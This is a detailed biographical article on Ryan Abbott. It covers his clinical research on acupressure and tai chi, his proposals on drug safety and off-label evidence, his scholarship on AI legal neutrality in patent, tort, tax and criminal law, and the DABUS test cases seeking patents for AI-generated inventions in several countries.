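# Ryan Abbott: Career of a Physician, Lawyer and Scholar of AI Law

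## Training in medicine and law, and early work on health, to 2016

Ryan Abbott is a physician and lawyer, Professor of Law and Health Sciences at the University of Surrey in England, and a mediator and arbitrator. He is known for arguing that the law should not treat artificial intelligence (AI) and people differently without good reason when they do the same task, and for leading test cases that seek patents and copyright for things AI systems made. He began his career in health, working on Chinese medicine, clinical trials and drug safety law.

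### Degrees and licences

In 2005, Abbott earned a bachelor's degree from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a master's in traditional Oriental medicine from Emperor's College, also in California. The fullest dated record of his training is *Ryan Abbott, M.D., Esq., FCIArb*, his profile at JAMS, a private US provider of mediators and arbitrators that he joined in 2018. The profile includes a summer studying Mandarin in Shanghai in 2002. *Ryan Abbott*, an entry in the business directory The Org, gives his bachelor's subject as "Integrative Medical Theory".

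He then earned an MD at the University of California, San Diego, and a JD, the American professional law degree, at Yale. JAMS dates both degrees to 2011, while Yale Law School lists him with the class of 2010. From 2011 to 2012 he did an internship, the first year of hospital training after a medical degree, at Santa Clara Valley Medical Center in California. JAMS lists no residency, the longer training that leads to a specialty.

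According to his website, Ryan Abbott holds American licences in medicine, acupuncture and patent law, and is a solicitor advocate in England and Wales. He held the acupuncture licence first. UCLA Health called him a licensed acupuncturist in *UCLA Study Shows Tai Chi May Help Alleviate Tension Headaches*, its press release on a 2007 trial. According to JAMS, he has been registered with the US Patent and Trademark Office since 2011, which allows him to file patent applications and argue for them before the Office. He has been an attorney in California and New York since 2012.

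A solicitor advocate is a solicitor who may also argue cases in the higher courts. JAMS gives 2017 as the year Abbott became one, but UCLA Alumni's *Ryan Abbott '05, M.D.* (December 2018) still called him a "non-practicing" solicitor. Perhaps he became a solicitor in 2017 and gained the right to argue in the higher courts later.

Abbott is certified by the American Board of Legal Medicine, a private body that certifies people who have trained in both medicine and law. Its certification is not a licence to practise either, and it does not cover a clinical specialty such as surgery. UCLA Alumni called him a "board-certified physician", which most readers would take to mean a specialist, but legal medicine is the only board certification that he and JAMS name.

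The patent qualification is the most relevant to his later work. A patent gives its holder the sole right to make, use, sell or import an invention, generally for twenty years. The application must name an inventor, but the inventor need not own the patent. University researchers, for example, usually have to sign their rights over to the university. In *Big Data and Pharmacovigilance* (2013), Abbott gave an example of how narrow a patent can be. Someone who discovers that an old drug treats a new disease may be able to patent that use. Once the drug's original patent expired, other companies could still sell it, but they could not market it for the new disease.

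To be patented, an invention must also not be obvious, a requirement called inventive step in Europe. Patent examiners and judges ask whether a hypothetical person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the invention obvious, given what was already known. In an abstract on the University of Surrey's page *Professor Ryan Abbott*, Abbott describes this person as a worker with limited knowledge who does not innovate. The more the law assumes this person knows, the harder it is to get a patent.

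### Clinical research

Abbott was publishing clinical research before he had a medical degree. Much of it came from UCLA's Center for East-West Medicine, whose director, Ka-Kit Hui, co-wrote all four studies below. Physicians at the centre lead teams that combine conventional care with traditional Chinese medicine, as Abbott and Hui explained in *Perineal Self-Acupressure's Mechanism of Action* (2015).

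The earliest study tested tai chi, a slow Chinese exercise, on people with tension headaches. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Tai Chi for Tension Headaches* (2007), Abbott, Hui and colleagues randomly assigned 47 adults to 15 weeks of classes or a waiting list. The tai chi group improved more on headache impact, pain, energy and emotional well-being. But only 30 participants finished, 13 from the classes and 17 from the waiting list. The waiting-list group had also started out healthier on five measures, so the researchers had to adjust the results statistically. Everyone knew who was getting tai chi, and the outcomes were the participants' own ratings, so hope may explain some of the improvement. The trial scored 3 out of 10 on PEDro, a database that rates trials of physical therapies.

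In 2007 Abbott also surveyed American medical students about complementary medicine, meaning treatments outside conventional practice, such as acupuncture or homeopathy. *Medical Student Attitudes toward Complementary, Alternative and Integrative Medicine* (Abbott, Hui and colleagues, 2011) is based on 1,770 usable responses to a new 30-item questionnaire. The students liked the principles better than the treatments, averaging 6.11 on a scale from one to seven for items on the link between mind, body and spirit, and 4.69 for items on the therapies themselves. The most frequent complaint in their written comments was lack of evidence.

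Those 1,770 students came from 64 of the 126 schools that the team approached, and made up about 3% of all medical students in the country. The true response rate is unknown because some schools e-mailed every student and others only posted a notice. Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. They had also worded all 30 items favourably, reasoning that mixing positive and negative items makes scores less reliable. As a result, a student who tends to agree with any survey statement would appear enthusiastic.

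The constipation trial at UCLA was larger and better than the tai chi one. The trial, reported in *Effect of Perineal Self-Acupressure on Constipation*, tested a technique in which patients press repeatedly on the skin between the genitals and the anus before a bowel movement. Abbott, Ayres and colleagues gave 100 patients written advice on standard treatments and also taught half of them the technique, in three to five minutes with a plastic model. After a month, quality of life had improved by 0.76 points in the trained group and 0.17 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was 0.59 points (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.81). When they planned the trial, the researchers had taken half a point as the smallest change that would matter to patients.

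Ninety-one patients completed the trial, a great improvement on the tai chi study. The groups were uneven by chance, with men making up 34% of the trained patients and 16% of the others. Abbott and colleagues named the lack of blinding as the trial's main weakness, since patients who guessed that they were getting something special may have reported better results for that reason alone. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, covered the trial and noted that no randomised trial had validated the technique before. On this evidence, the technique may be worth trying because it is cheap, apparently safe and takes five minutes to teach, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

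Abbott kept up this research long after law had become his main work. During the COVID-19 pandemic Abbott, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Acupressure for Perception of Stress*, recruited 159 health workers, about half of them nurses. One group received a video and written instructions for pressing four points on each side of the body, for a total of about eight minutes a day, while the other group waited. After two months perceived stress had fallen by 3.2 points more in the acupressure group, and its mental health score had risen by 10.1 points. The waiting group's score also rose, by 4.1 points, without treatment. Only the remaining gain of about six points could be due to the intervention, and a placebo effect could account for some of that.

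Dropout further weakens the result. Forty-nine people left the acupressure group and 36 left the waiting group, together more than half of all participants, and those who found the exercises useless had the least reason to stay. In the 2023 article, Abbott and colleagues also slightly overstated the earlier trial's results. They wrote that the constipation patients had improved significantly in both physical and mental health, but in the original comparison between the groups, the difference in mental health fell just short of significance (p = 0.061).

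### First posts

Abbott became an associate professor at Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles in 2012, straight after his internship, and stayed until 2016. While teaching, he was also of counsel at One LLP from 2013 to 2016, meaning a lawyer attached to the firm but not a partner. In 2014 he became general counsel and medical director of Abcentra, a biotechnology company, where he stayed in that post until 2021, according to JAMS.

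By November 2013 Abbott was a visiting assistant professor at UCLA's medical school, a post The Org dates to 2013–2015. By December 2018 he was an adjunct assistant professor there, and JAMS now lists him at the higher rank of adjunct associate professor. By the time he moved from Southwestern to Surrey in 2016, he had begun to write about inventions made by computers.

His legal writing in these years often dealt with money, particularly who has a reason to pay for medical evidence. In a 2012 article, as summarised by the University of Surrey, he proposed government prizes and limited intellectual property rights to get complementary treatments tested, with insurers covering those that worked. That year he and colleagues in Jordan also estimated that stronger drug patents and data protection had cost the country's private patients about 18 million dollars in 2004 by delaying cheap generics.

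### Paying outsiders to find bad drugs

Abbott's main proposal on drug safety addresses a gap in what regulators know. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs based on trials in selected volunteers, who are few compared with the people who later take the drugs. Abbott cites simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The FDA approved it in 1991 based on controlled studies of 2,423 patients, and in 2011 alone American healthcare providers wrote almost a hundred million prescriptions for it. A side effect that harms one patient in ten thousand could easily go undetected in the trials and still injure many people.

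By 2013 the government was funding health information exchanges, networks through which hospitals and doctors share patients' records. Researchers could search these records for drug harms that clinical trials had missed. The patent-law blog Written Description (2013) pointed out that the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and drug companies already had some reason to look. Abbott thought this was not enough, because the FDA was short of money and information, companies earn more while their drugs stay on the market, and academics and insurers had only weak motives to monitor drugs for harm.

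He took his remedy from the False Claims Act, under which a private person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Such people started 92% of the government's false-claims actions in 2011. Fox (2013), in *Big Data and Pharmacovigilance, Part II*, described Abbott's version as the government paying private parties to help the FDA watch drugs after approval. It would work like this:

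1. Someone with original data or an original analysis files it with the FDA. Forwarding another team's published study would not count, and once one party has filed an analysis, nobody else can claim for repeating it.
2. The FDA screens the filing and passes on only those with merit. It could charge petitioners a fee, and make those with baseless claims pay the company's costs.
3. At a hearing before the agency, the petitioner argues for withdrawing the drug or changing its label, and the company defends it.
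4. If the FDA acts, it asks whether it would have done so "but for" the petition. Only if the answer is no does the petitioner collect.
5. The government pays, out of what it saves on patients with public insurance who no longer take a harmful or useless drug.

The last step draws on strict liability, the rule that someone can be liable for harm even if no one was careless. The petitioner would earn a reward even if the company did nothing wrong. If the company had misrepresented its drug's risks and benefits through negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, it would pay the reward itself from the drug's revenue. For wilful or reckless conduct, it could owe three times the damages. Abbott also wanted to ban private settlements, or at least require the FDA to approve them, because a company could otherwise pay a petitioner to drop the petition.

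His example throughout is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew after it had caused many deaths. He uses it to show how the existing system fails and what a bounty might have changed. Vioxx suits the argument well because many people took it, the harm was grave, and Merck had a lot of revenue to protect. Abbott intended petitioners to earn little for a less widely used drug with a milder side effect. He rejected a flat fee because rewards under environmental law had drawn people to the violations that were easiest to find.

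False alarms are a harder problem. People who take a drug differ from people who do not, often because they are sicker, so a search through millions of records will turn up harms that the drug did not cause. Prizes would encourage more of these searches. Abbott would give the FDA and the company access to every petitioner's data and methods, which should expose many bad claims. But the FDA would have to check them, and he wanted to bring in outsiders because the agency lacked resources. Fees might cover part of the cost. The rewards would probably need an act of Congress, which Abbott conceded in *Transforming the Nature of Drug Safety Regulation* (2013) was a "significant political challenge".

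### Grading the evidence for off-label use

The United States approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for any use. About a fifth of all prescriptions are off-label, meaning outside the approved uses. Companies may not freely promote off-label uses, but the penalties have sometimes been small relative to their sales. Abbott noted that Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine in 2009 equaled less than three weeks of its sales.

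Abbott took up the problem with Ian Ayres, the Yale law professor who had worked with him on the constipation trial. Their article *Evidence and Extrapolation* (2014), whose abstract the University of Surrey reproduces, treats off-label use as a question of how far evidence for one use of a drug applies to others. A drug that works for one condition may work for another, or in children, or at a higher dose, and a close chemical relative may work too. Forbidding all these uses before full trials would deny patients helpful treatments. But the existing rule is too lax, because doctors can prescribe a drug off-label for decades without anyone finding out whether it works.

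Abbott and Ayres wanted to let off-label use begin and require evidence for it later. To track how doctors were using drugs, companies would report off-label use to the FDA each year, and the diagnosis would appear in side-effect reports, in claims to the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid and, for some drugs, on the prescription itself. The FDA would then decide which uses needed testing and order many more studies of drugs already on sale than it did at the time. Finally, labels would sort uses into tiers by the strength of their evidence, instead of only dividing them into approved and unapproved. Insurers could pay less for poorly supported uses, and courts could consider the tier when a patient sued.

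In a companion piece that year, they called this approach Bayesian, after the probability rule for revising a belief as evidence comes in. The regulator first estimates whether the new use is safe and effective, based on what it knows about the old one. It then gathers more data where the likely benefit justifies the expense, and moves the new use up or down a tier based on the results.

The plan depends on somebody paying for the tests. A company with a patent may profit from proving a new use, but many drugs used off-label are old and cheap. Abbott had observed a year earlier that generic drug makers are less likely to have the money for costly trials.

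## How Abbott came to AI, and what he has argued, 2013–2026

By his own account, Abbott became interested in AI around 2013 or 2014 through two of his jobs. He was teaching patent law, including the rules on who counts as an inventor, and working as a patent attorney in the life sciences, where he met companies that advertised AI for contract research. The AI was doing the sort of work that tends to make a person an inventor. He told Korenberg and Hamer, in *Me, myself & AI*, an interview for the patent firm Kilburn & Strode, that companies had concerns about this but very little guidance and essentially no case law. The dates fit his teaching at Southwestern and his work for One LLP.

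Abbott joined the University of Surrey in June 2016, according to *Patenting AI-Generated Inventions*, a case study that the university submitted to the national assessment of British research. His website lists him as a professor from that year, and also as a director of research until 2018. The university dates his PhD thesis, *The Reasonable Robot*, to 17 November 2020, when he had been a professor for four years and had already published a book with the same title.

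### Computers as inventors

Abbott's first work on the subject was a 2016 book chapter, "Hal the Inventor". He made the fuller argument that year in *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, a Boston College Law Review article about AI-generated inventions, meaning those for which no human did what the law traditionally requires of an inventor.

Abbott gave Korenberg and Hamer two contrasting examples. In the first, an engineer writes software to design one industrial component, chooses the training data, sets the criteria and picks the best of ten designs. The engineer is the inventor, and the AI is a tool. In the second, one team writes a general design program, another supplies existing drawings, and a third runs the program on a well-known problem and gets a single design that obviously works. Abbott sees no clear human inventor in this case. Between these cases, whether a person counts as the inventor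 depends on the facts, and perhaps on the country.

In the 2016 article he wrote that the US Patent Office had already granted patents on computers' inventions, although the Office, Congress and the courts had never explicitly considered whether a computer could be an inventor. He thought the Constitution's patent clause allowed a computer to be one. Although computers do not respond to incentives, he argued, the people who build and use them will invest more if they can patent what the computers produce. He concluded that the law should accept the computer as inventor and let its owner hold the patent.

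The University of Surrey case study gives further reasons. Companies that cannot patent an AI's output may keep it secret, and patents would help bring AI-designed drugs to market. It is also dishonest for people to take credit for inventions that a machine made, and doing so makes the title of inventor mean less for everyone who has earned it.

In his 2020 book *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott cites Siemens as evidence of the problem. In 2019 the company reported that it could not file for protection on several AI-generated inventions because it could not identify a person who qualified as inventor. But Abbott told Korenberg and Hamer that patent offices generally do not question the inventor an applicant names. A less careful company could name an employee and would probably get its patent, though a rival might later challenge it in court. Abbott even suggested that companies organise their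 research so that they can point to a person who did something traditionally inventive. These workarounds make it hard to know how much innovation the human-inventor rule prevents, but the argument about false credit does not depend on how much it does.

### Liability for machines safer than people

Abbott turned next to tort law, the rules for when someone must pay for an injury. A driver who hits a pedestrian usually has to pay only if the driver was negligent. If driving software causes the same accident, the software is treated as a product and its maker is strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it was not negligent. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argued that this difference discourages companies from replacing people with machines even when the machines are safer.

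Under his proposal, a manufacturer would first have to prove that its machine is safer on average than a reasonable person. The court would then ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the machine did, as it would for a human driver. If the machine's act fell short of that standard, the manufacturer would pay damages, however well it had designed the machine. The rule would cover only tasks that a person could reasonably do. In a self-driving taxi, it would apply to the driving software, while the maker of the engine would remain strictly liable.

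Abbott drew on his work on drug safety to address the problem of proof. He would let injured people challenge a manufacturer's safety figures in court, much as he had wanted outsiders to challenge drug companies. If Tesla had predicted one death per 200 million miles and the plaintiffs showed one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again. The negligence rule would still apply to a car that was ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe in rain. Its maker would probably still lose a case over a crash in the rain, because a reasonable driver would have done better.

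He considered making the car's owner pay, but owners are often the most likely victims and manufacturers are best able to improve safety. He also considered subsidies, such as vouchers for people who trade in conventional cars. He preferred negligence because it would need no government money or new agency.

The case for speeding up the change rests on a calculation from Abbott's book, which Conklin (2020) repeats in *The Reasonable Robot Standard*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving car causes one per billion, and each drives ten billion miles. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the self-driving car ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human driver with a second self-driving car reduces it to 20. Abbott also cites a real figure, that 94% of crashes involve human error, but this is weaker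 support than it looks because software can make mistakes that people do not. His requirement that the manufacturer prove safety first is a good safeguard against this.

Abbott accepted that victims would find it harder to win compensation, but he thought most consumers would rather avoid an accident than improve their odds of being paid for one. That is probably right for the public as a whole, though it does not help someone whom a machine has injured without negligence. It is also unclear how much liability the change would remove. Strict product liability applies when a product is defective, so the answer depends largely on when courts would call driving software defective. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thought that experts' calls to upend conventional liability were unnecessary, and proposed ways for courts to decide fault more efficiently.

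In the book, Abbott called the negligence rule for machines the least important part of his argument about torts. Once machines are much safer than people and practical to use, he wants courts to hold people to the machine's standard. Today a driver who cannot stop for a child running out at night is probably not liable, but under Abbott's standard she would be if a self-driving car could have stopped. People could still drive, but they would pay for nearly every accident they caused. Conklin applied the same reasoning to a doctor who misses a tumour that AI would have spotted on an X-ray, even if most doctors would have missed it too.

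### Taxes on work and machines

Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) argue in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* that tax law has the opposite bias. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but none on a machine. It can also deduct the cost of some equipment early, which may be worth more than deducting wages as it pays them.

In an invented example, a US employer pays a worker $50,000 and owes 7.65% in payroll tax, or $3,825, so the worker costs $53,825. A machine can do the same work for $52,000. The worker is $2,000 cheaper before payroll tax but $1,825 more expensive after it, so the employer buys the machine.

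The government loses the payroll tax and, unless the worker finds another job, the worker's income tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider made what they called a very rough estimate of the total. The consultancy McKinsey had calculated that existing technology could automate work worth $2.7 trillion a year in American wages, and workers pay 25% to 55% in taxes of all kinds. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $0.7 to $1.5 trillion a year. But the government would lose that much only if employers automated all this work and none of the workers found another taxed job.

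Abbott and Bogenschneider wanted a tax system that was at least neutral between people and robots and that protected government revenue. They suggested some combination of denying companies deductions for automated workers, charging an automation tax modelled on unemployment schemes, giving tax breaks for human workers and raising corporate tax. In an earlier summary, *How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers* (2017), they noted that stronger versions of these measures could be used to slow automation deliberately, as Bill Gates had suggested that year.

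By 2020 Abbott was less keen on a special tax. He wrote in the book that it would complicate the tax system and penalise businesses that really were more productive with fewer people. He preferred higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains. In a later summary, *“The Reasonable Robot” tackles AI’s impact on the economy*, he called for abolishing employment taxes. That would end the bias in the example above, but he had estimated in the book that abolishing payroll taxes would cost about 35% of federal revenue, which would have to come from somewhere else.

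Kisska-Schulze and Mock opposed a robot tax in *The Robotic Revolution* (2021), arguing that forecasts of job losses are a poor basis for tax policy and that nobody can define "robot" clearly enough. The definition problem is serious for an automation tax, but a general rise in corporate tax avoids it. Conklin objected that Abbott ignored the taxes paid by people who design, build and maintain the machines. He also pointed out that tax revenue had risen along with technology for sixty years, and that US unemployment was at a fifty-year low in 2019.

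Abbott had allowed for some of this, writing that automation might again create more jobs than it destroyed, and that revenue should recover if displaced workers found similar work. The bias towards machines remains, since an employer saves the same payroll tax whether or not the worker finds another job.

### What becomes obvious

When the 2016 article appeared, Abbott told The Register that computers might eventually be "responsible for most innovation" (*AI software should be able to register its own patents*, 2016). In *Everything is Obvious* (UCLA Law Review, 2019), he took up a second problem this would create for patent law, asking what should happen to the obviousness test when ordinary skilled workers have machines that invent.

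Once such machines are standard in a field, he argued, examiners should imagine a skilled person using one, or the machine itself. A machine can draw on everything published in any field, so more inventions will be obvious by its standard than by a person's. As machines improve, fewer inventions will pass the test, and eventually none will. In *Everything Is Obvious*, a short version of the article in Intellectual Property Watch, Abbott warned that if the test stayed the same, average workers could routinely patent what their machines produced. This would harm the public, because patents restrict competition and these inventions would have appeared anyway.

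Korenberg objected that the law at first refuses a patent because there is no human inventor, and by the time it accepts AI inventors, using AI may be so routine that the invention is obvious. Abbott replied that the two problems arise at different times. While only a few companies have an exceptional AI, it should not set the standard for obviousness, because other researchers cannot use it. Patents would encourage its development in the meantime. Once everyone can invent "with trivial ease", the standard should rise. This answer is consistent, but courts would need to find out which AI systems researchers in each field commonly use, and companies may keep that secret.

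### Whether to punish AI

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Alex Sarch considered cases where an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, such as buying illegal drugs, and no human is criminally responsible. The usual objection to punishing the AI is that it cannot have a guilty mind. According to the abstract reproduced by the University of Surrey, Abbott and Sarch did not think this objection was decisive. The law already punishes corporations, which have no minds either, by attributing people's mental states to them, and some crimes require no guilty mind.

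Punishing AI could also make developers and owners more careful, as Conklin explains, and victims would see the law condemn what had happened to them. Abbott and Sarch still concluded against it, because it would require radical changes to the law and could have significant drawbacks. For example, people might take punishment as a sign that AI is the moral equal of humans and deserves the same rights. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps wider civil liability.

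### AI legal neutrality

Abbott brought these arguments together in *The Reasonable Robot*, which Cambridge University Press published in June 2020. Its central principle, AI legal neutrality, is that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour without good reason. He argues that tax law favours machines while tort and patent law favour people, mostly without lawmakers intending it. He found good reason to keep treating AI and people differently in criminal law.

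Neutrality does not give AI rights. Abbott wrote that AI lacks humanlike consciousness and interests and so does not morally deserve them. He compared it to a corporation, which can own property and sign contracts only because this is useful to people. He would consider giving AI a legal right if that were also useful to people, for example if self-driving cars needed to hold their own insurance to compensate pedestrians. But he does not advocate legal personhood for AI in the book. Even his patent proposal, which would name the AI as inventor, would give the patent to the AI's owner.

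He also presented neutrality as a default that other considerations can outweigh. Even if an AI were better than a soldier at identifying military targets, there could be reasons not to let it decide whom to kill. A short Law Gazette review of *The Reasonable Robot* noted that Abbott conceded identical treatment would be undesirable.

Abbott's proposals are not strictly neutral between people and machines. A manufacturer would have to prove that its machine was safer than a person before the negligence rule applied, a test no human driver has to pass. In each area, his recommendations follow from the purpose of the law, such as preventing accidents or encouraging invention. Neutrality is most useful for spotting old rules that unintentionally favour people or machines.

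### Reviews and replies

Chesterman (2021) reviewed Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* for the International and Comparative Law Quarterly and called it "accessible and illuminating". A year later Abbott reviewed Chesterman's book on regulating AI in the same journal. Christian Mammen, of the law firm Womble Bond, was more doubtful. According to Practice Source's *Book Review*, he thought neutrality might be problematic but wanted lawyers to heed Abbott's call to rethink the law. The publisher also quotes Mammen as saying that anyone interested in AI and law should read the book, but this is poor evidence of what he thought because it comes from the publisher's own description.

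Craig (2022) made a more basic objection in *The Relational Robot*. Craig found neutrality interesting but potentially dangerous as a default, because it relies on comparing people and machines that are not really equivalent and neglects the values behind existing laws. One reason for strict liability, for example, is that a manufacturer can usually absorb the cost of an accident better than a victim can, and this remains true when the product drives as well as a person.

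Abbott responded to Craig and other commentators in *Rational Robots* (2022), published in the Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies. He had already answered them in part in his book, which allows the law to treat AI differently for good reason. The remaining dispute is over who should have to justify the difference. By default, Abbott puts that burden on anyone who wants a special rule for AI, even a long-standing one.

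### Copyright and later work

In *Disrupting Creativity* (2023), Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman applied the argument to copyright, which American law denies to works made by AI alone. They argued that American copyright has traditionally served the public by encouraging people to create and distribute new works, and that protecting AI's output would encourage people to develop and use creative AI. An AI has no claim to copyright if the purpose is to reward authors, because it has no interests to protect. Abbott and Rothman also wanted the law to name the AI as author when it does an author's work, partly for transparency and partly to protect human authors.

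The incentive argument is weaker for copyright than for patents. Abbott himself had predicted to Korenberg and Hamer that AI would produce "massive amounts of mediocre-quality works at almost no marginal cost". If such works cost almost nothing to make, people will make them without copyright. The case for protection is stronger where a work still takes a large investment, or where someone must spend money to bring it to an audience.

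Most of his other recent books and papers also deal with intellectual property. He edited a research handbook on AI and intellectual property in 2022 and co-wrote a 2024 textbook on international intellectual property, according to his website. The latest-dated item on the University of Surrey's list of his publications is an article with Rothman on lessons from his patent and copyright test cases. The list dates it 2025, but the same entry places it in a 2023 issue of the journal.

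### His expectations for AI

Abbott has been optimistic about AI but has expected it to be disruptive. Interviewed about the 2016 article, he told Science Node that creative computers need not mean fewer jobs, "at least not in the short term". Four years later he told JURIST, in *A Review of “The Reasonable Robot”*, that people would still find satisfaction in doing things that machines do better, just as he still plays chess although a computer can beat him. He also favoured more redistribution through taxes, and wrote in the book that if AI caused lasting unemployment, the tax revenue could pay for a universal basic income.

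Abbott told Korenberg and Hamer that artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle intellectual tasks about as broadly as a person, was "likely decades away" at a minimum. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in 2020 or 2021, because it followed his 2020 book and he still spoke of mass-produced AI works as something to come. It is therefore not a reliable guide to his views in 2026. In 2022, he and Claire Gregg wrote that AI was not taking over the world "any time soon". In 2023, he and Rothman predicted that AI would probably create a significant amount of art, music, software and writing before the end of the decade.

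## Test cases for AI-made inventions and art, 2018–2026

Two years after his first article on AI inventors, Abbott began testing its argument on real patent applications. The applications covered two inventions from Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who founded the company Imagination Engines. Thaler maintained that DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), an AI system he had built, had made both inventions by itself.

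One invention is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose bulges and pits repeat at smaller scales. The bulges of one container fit into the pits of another, so the containers lock together. The shape should also improve grip and heat transfer. The other invention is an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in a fractal rhythm to attract attention.

Abbott leads the Artificial Inventor Project, the unpaid international group of lawyers that brought the cases. According to the group's *Resources*, it based its work on his legal scholarship. Its *Team* lists him as responsible for the United States and the United Kingdom, with local lawyers handling most other countries, and the judgments confirm this.

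### Naming the inventor late

Thaler filed a British application for the container on 17 October 2018 and one for the light on 7 November. In both, he stated that he was not the inventor but named no one else, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). He did not name DABUS as the inventor until 23 July 2019.

The group had chosen Britain because the patent office there can check whether an invention is new and not obvious before it deals with the inventor's name. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* explains that both applications passed this preliminary check before Thaler named the machine as the inventor. That left the lack of a human inventor as the main obstacle. The group said it named DABUS out of honesty, and noted that a false statement about the inventor can be a crime in the United States and Canada.

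In 2019 the group combined the two inventions in one international application, which it then pursued in a total of 18 jurisdictions.

### Who owns what a machine makes

A machine cannot own an invention or sign it over to anyone, so Thaler needed another way to claim the patents. Abbott argued the point with Robert Jehan, a British patent attorney, first at a telephone hearing before the UK patent office in November 2019 and eventually in the Supreme Court. Their argument had four steps:

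1. Thaler owns DABUS.
2. Under an old legal doctrine called accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. A farmer who owns a cow owns her calf.
3. DABUS produced the inventions, so they belonged to Thaler as soon as they existed.
4. Under the Patents Act 1977, a person who did not make an invention can still receive the patent if a "rule of law" made that person its owner. Accession is such a rule.

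The patent office and the High Court rejected this. In the Court of Appeal in 2021, Thaler lost by two judges to one. All three agreed that a machine could not be an inventor, but Lord Justice Birss thought Thaler had done enough by honestly stating who he believed the inventor was and why he claimed the patent. In his view, the office did not need to be satisfied that the claim was good. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported Birss's reasoning when the case went to the Supreme Court.

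Five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously rejected Thaler's appeal in December 2023. The Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, held that this must be a natural person. Anyone else who wants the patent has to claim it through the inventor, as an employer does through an employee. DABUS was not an inventor, so Thaler could not claim the patents through it. He had also failed to name a person he believed to be the inventor, so under the Act his applications counted as withdrawn.

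Lord Kitchin also rejected the use of accession. The doctrine covers tangible things produced by other tangible things, and he saw "no principled basis" for extending it to ideas for a device. This part of the ruling is more open to argument. The project's examples of accession include bitcoin from a mining computer and the goodwill of a business, neither of which is tangible. But Thaler would have lost even if the judges had accepted these examples, because the Act required a human inventor.

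The judges did not decide whether AI-generated inventions should be patentable, which they regarded as a policy question. Abbott told Law360 that it was "now up to Parliament to change the law". He expected future disputes to be about how much a person must contribute to an invention made with AI.

At the hearing, Lord Kitchin had repeatedly asked Abbott and Jehan why Thaler did not name himself as the inventor, according to Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown*. The court added in its judgment that the result "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a tool. Two days after the judgment, Thaler filed a form naming himself in a divisional application, which is split off from an earlier application and can keep its filing date. He had filed that application in 2022 with a statement that he identified no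 person as the inventor, as The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) recounts.

The High Court rejected this attempt too, in September 2025. An addendum to the new form still credited DABUS, so the judge found the claim that Thaler was the inventor obviously defective. NIPC Law's *The End of DABUS?* (2025) reports that in November the judge refused permission to appeal. According to the project, the Court of Appeal then refused as well.

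### The American patent case

Thaler filed his American applications in July 2019. He signed the inventor's statement on the machine's behalf and added a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself. The US Patent and Trademark Office refused to accept a machine as inventor, and a district court agreed.

Abbott argued the appeal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), which three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided almost entirely on the word "individual". The Patent Act has defined an inventor as an "individual" since 2011, and the US Supreme Court had already held that the word, when used in a statute, means a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise. The judges found no such indication. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and inventors must swear that they believe they made the invention.

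Thaler's side pointed out that the Act lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that the way someone made an invention should not affect whether it is patentable. The judges answered that "whoever" must still meet the definition of an inventor, and that the second rule concerns obviousness. They called the argument that patents would encourage AI innovation speculative and would not let it override the Act's clear wording. Their reading of the statute is hard to fault, and it leaves Abbott's policy argument for Congress. The judges did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. In April 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

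### Results in other countries

In 2021 South Africa granted the first patent naming DABUS as inventor, with Thaler as owner. The country does not examine whether an invention is new or obvious. The project says South Africa does check formalities, including the inventor's name. But The IPKat pointed out that the office does not examine statements about inventorship in international applications, and called the significance of the grant "overblown". The patent is weak evidence that South African law accepts AI inventors, since no court there had to decide the question.

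The Australian victory was more substantial but did not last. In July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system could be an inventor. In April 2022 five judges of the same court unanimously reversed him in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*. Australian barristers argued Thaler's side in that appeal. The judges held that an invention must arise from the mind of a natural person, as The National Law Review's *Australia Re-Aligned with Major Jurisdictions for AI-Based Inventorship* reported. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

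In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, refused to let Thaler name DABUS as the inventor or to let him name nobody. It accepted his third fallback request, which named him as inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, but it considered the added words legally irrelevant. The project counts Germany as a success on a less cautious reading of the decision, in which the court held AI-generated inventions patentable and required only that a human cause the invention.

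The German judges wrote that a human contribution is enough if it "significantly influenced the overall success". They expressly left open whether owning the system is enough, or whether the person must train it, start the search or select the result. They also left open whether using AI might affect the test for obviousness. The judges sent the application back for examination rather than granting a patent. Thaler does have a German utility model from 2022, which is a shorter-lived form of protection.

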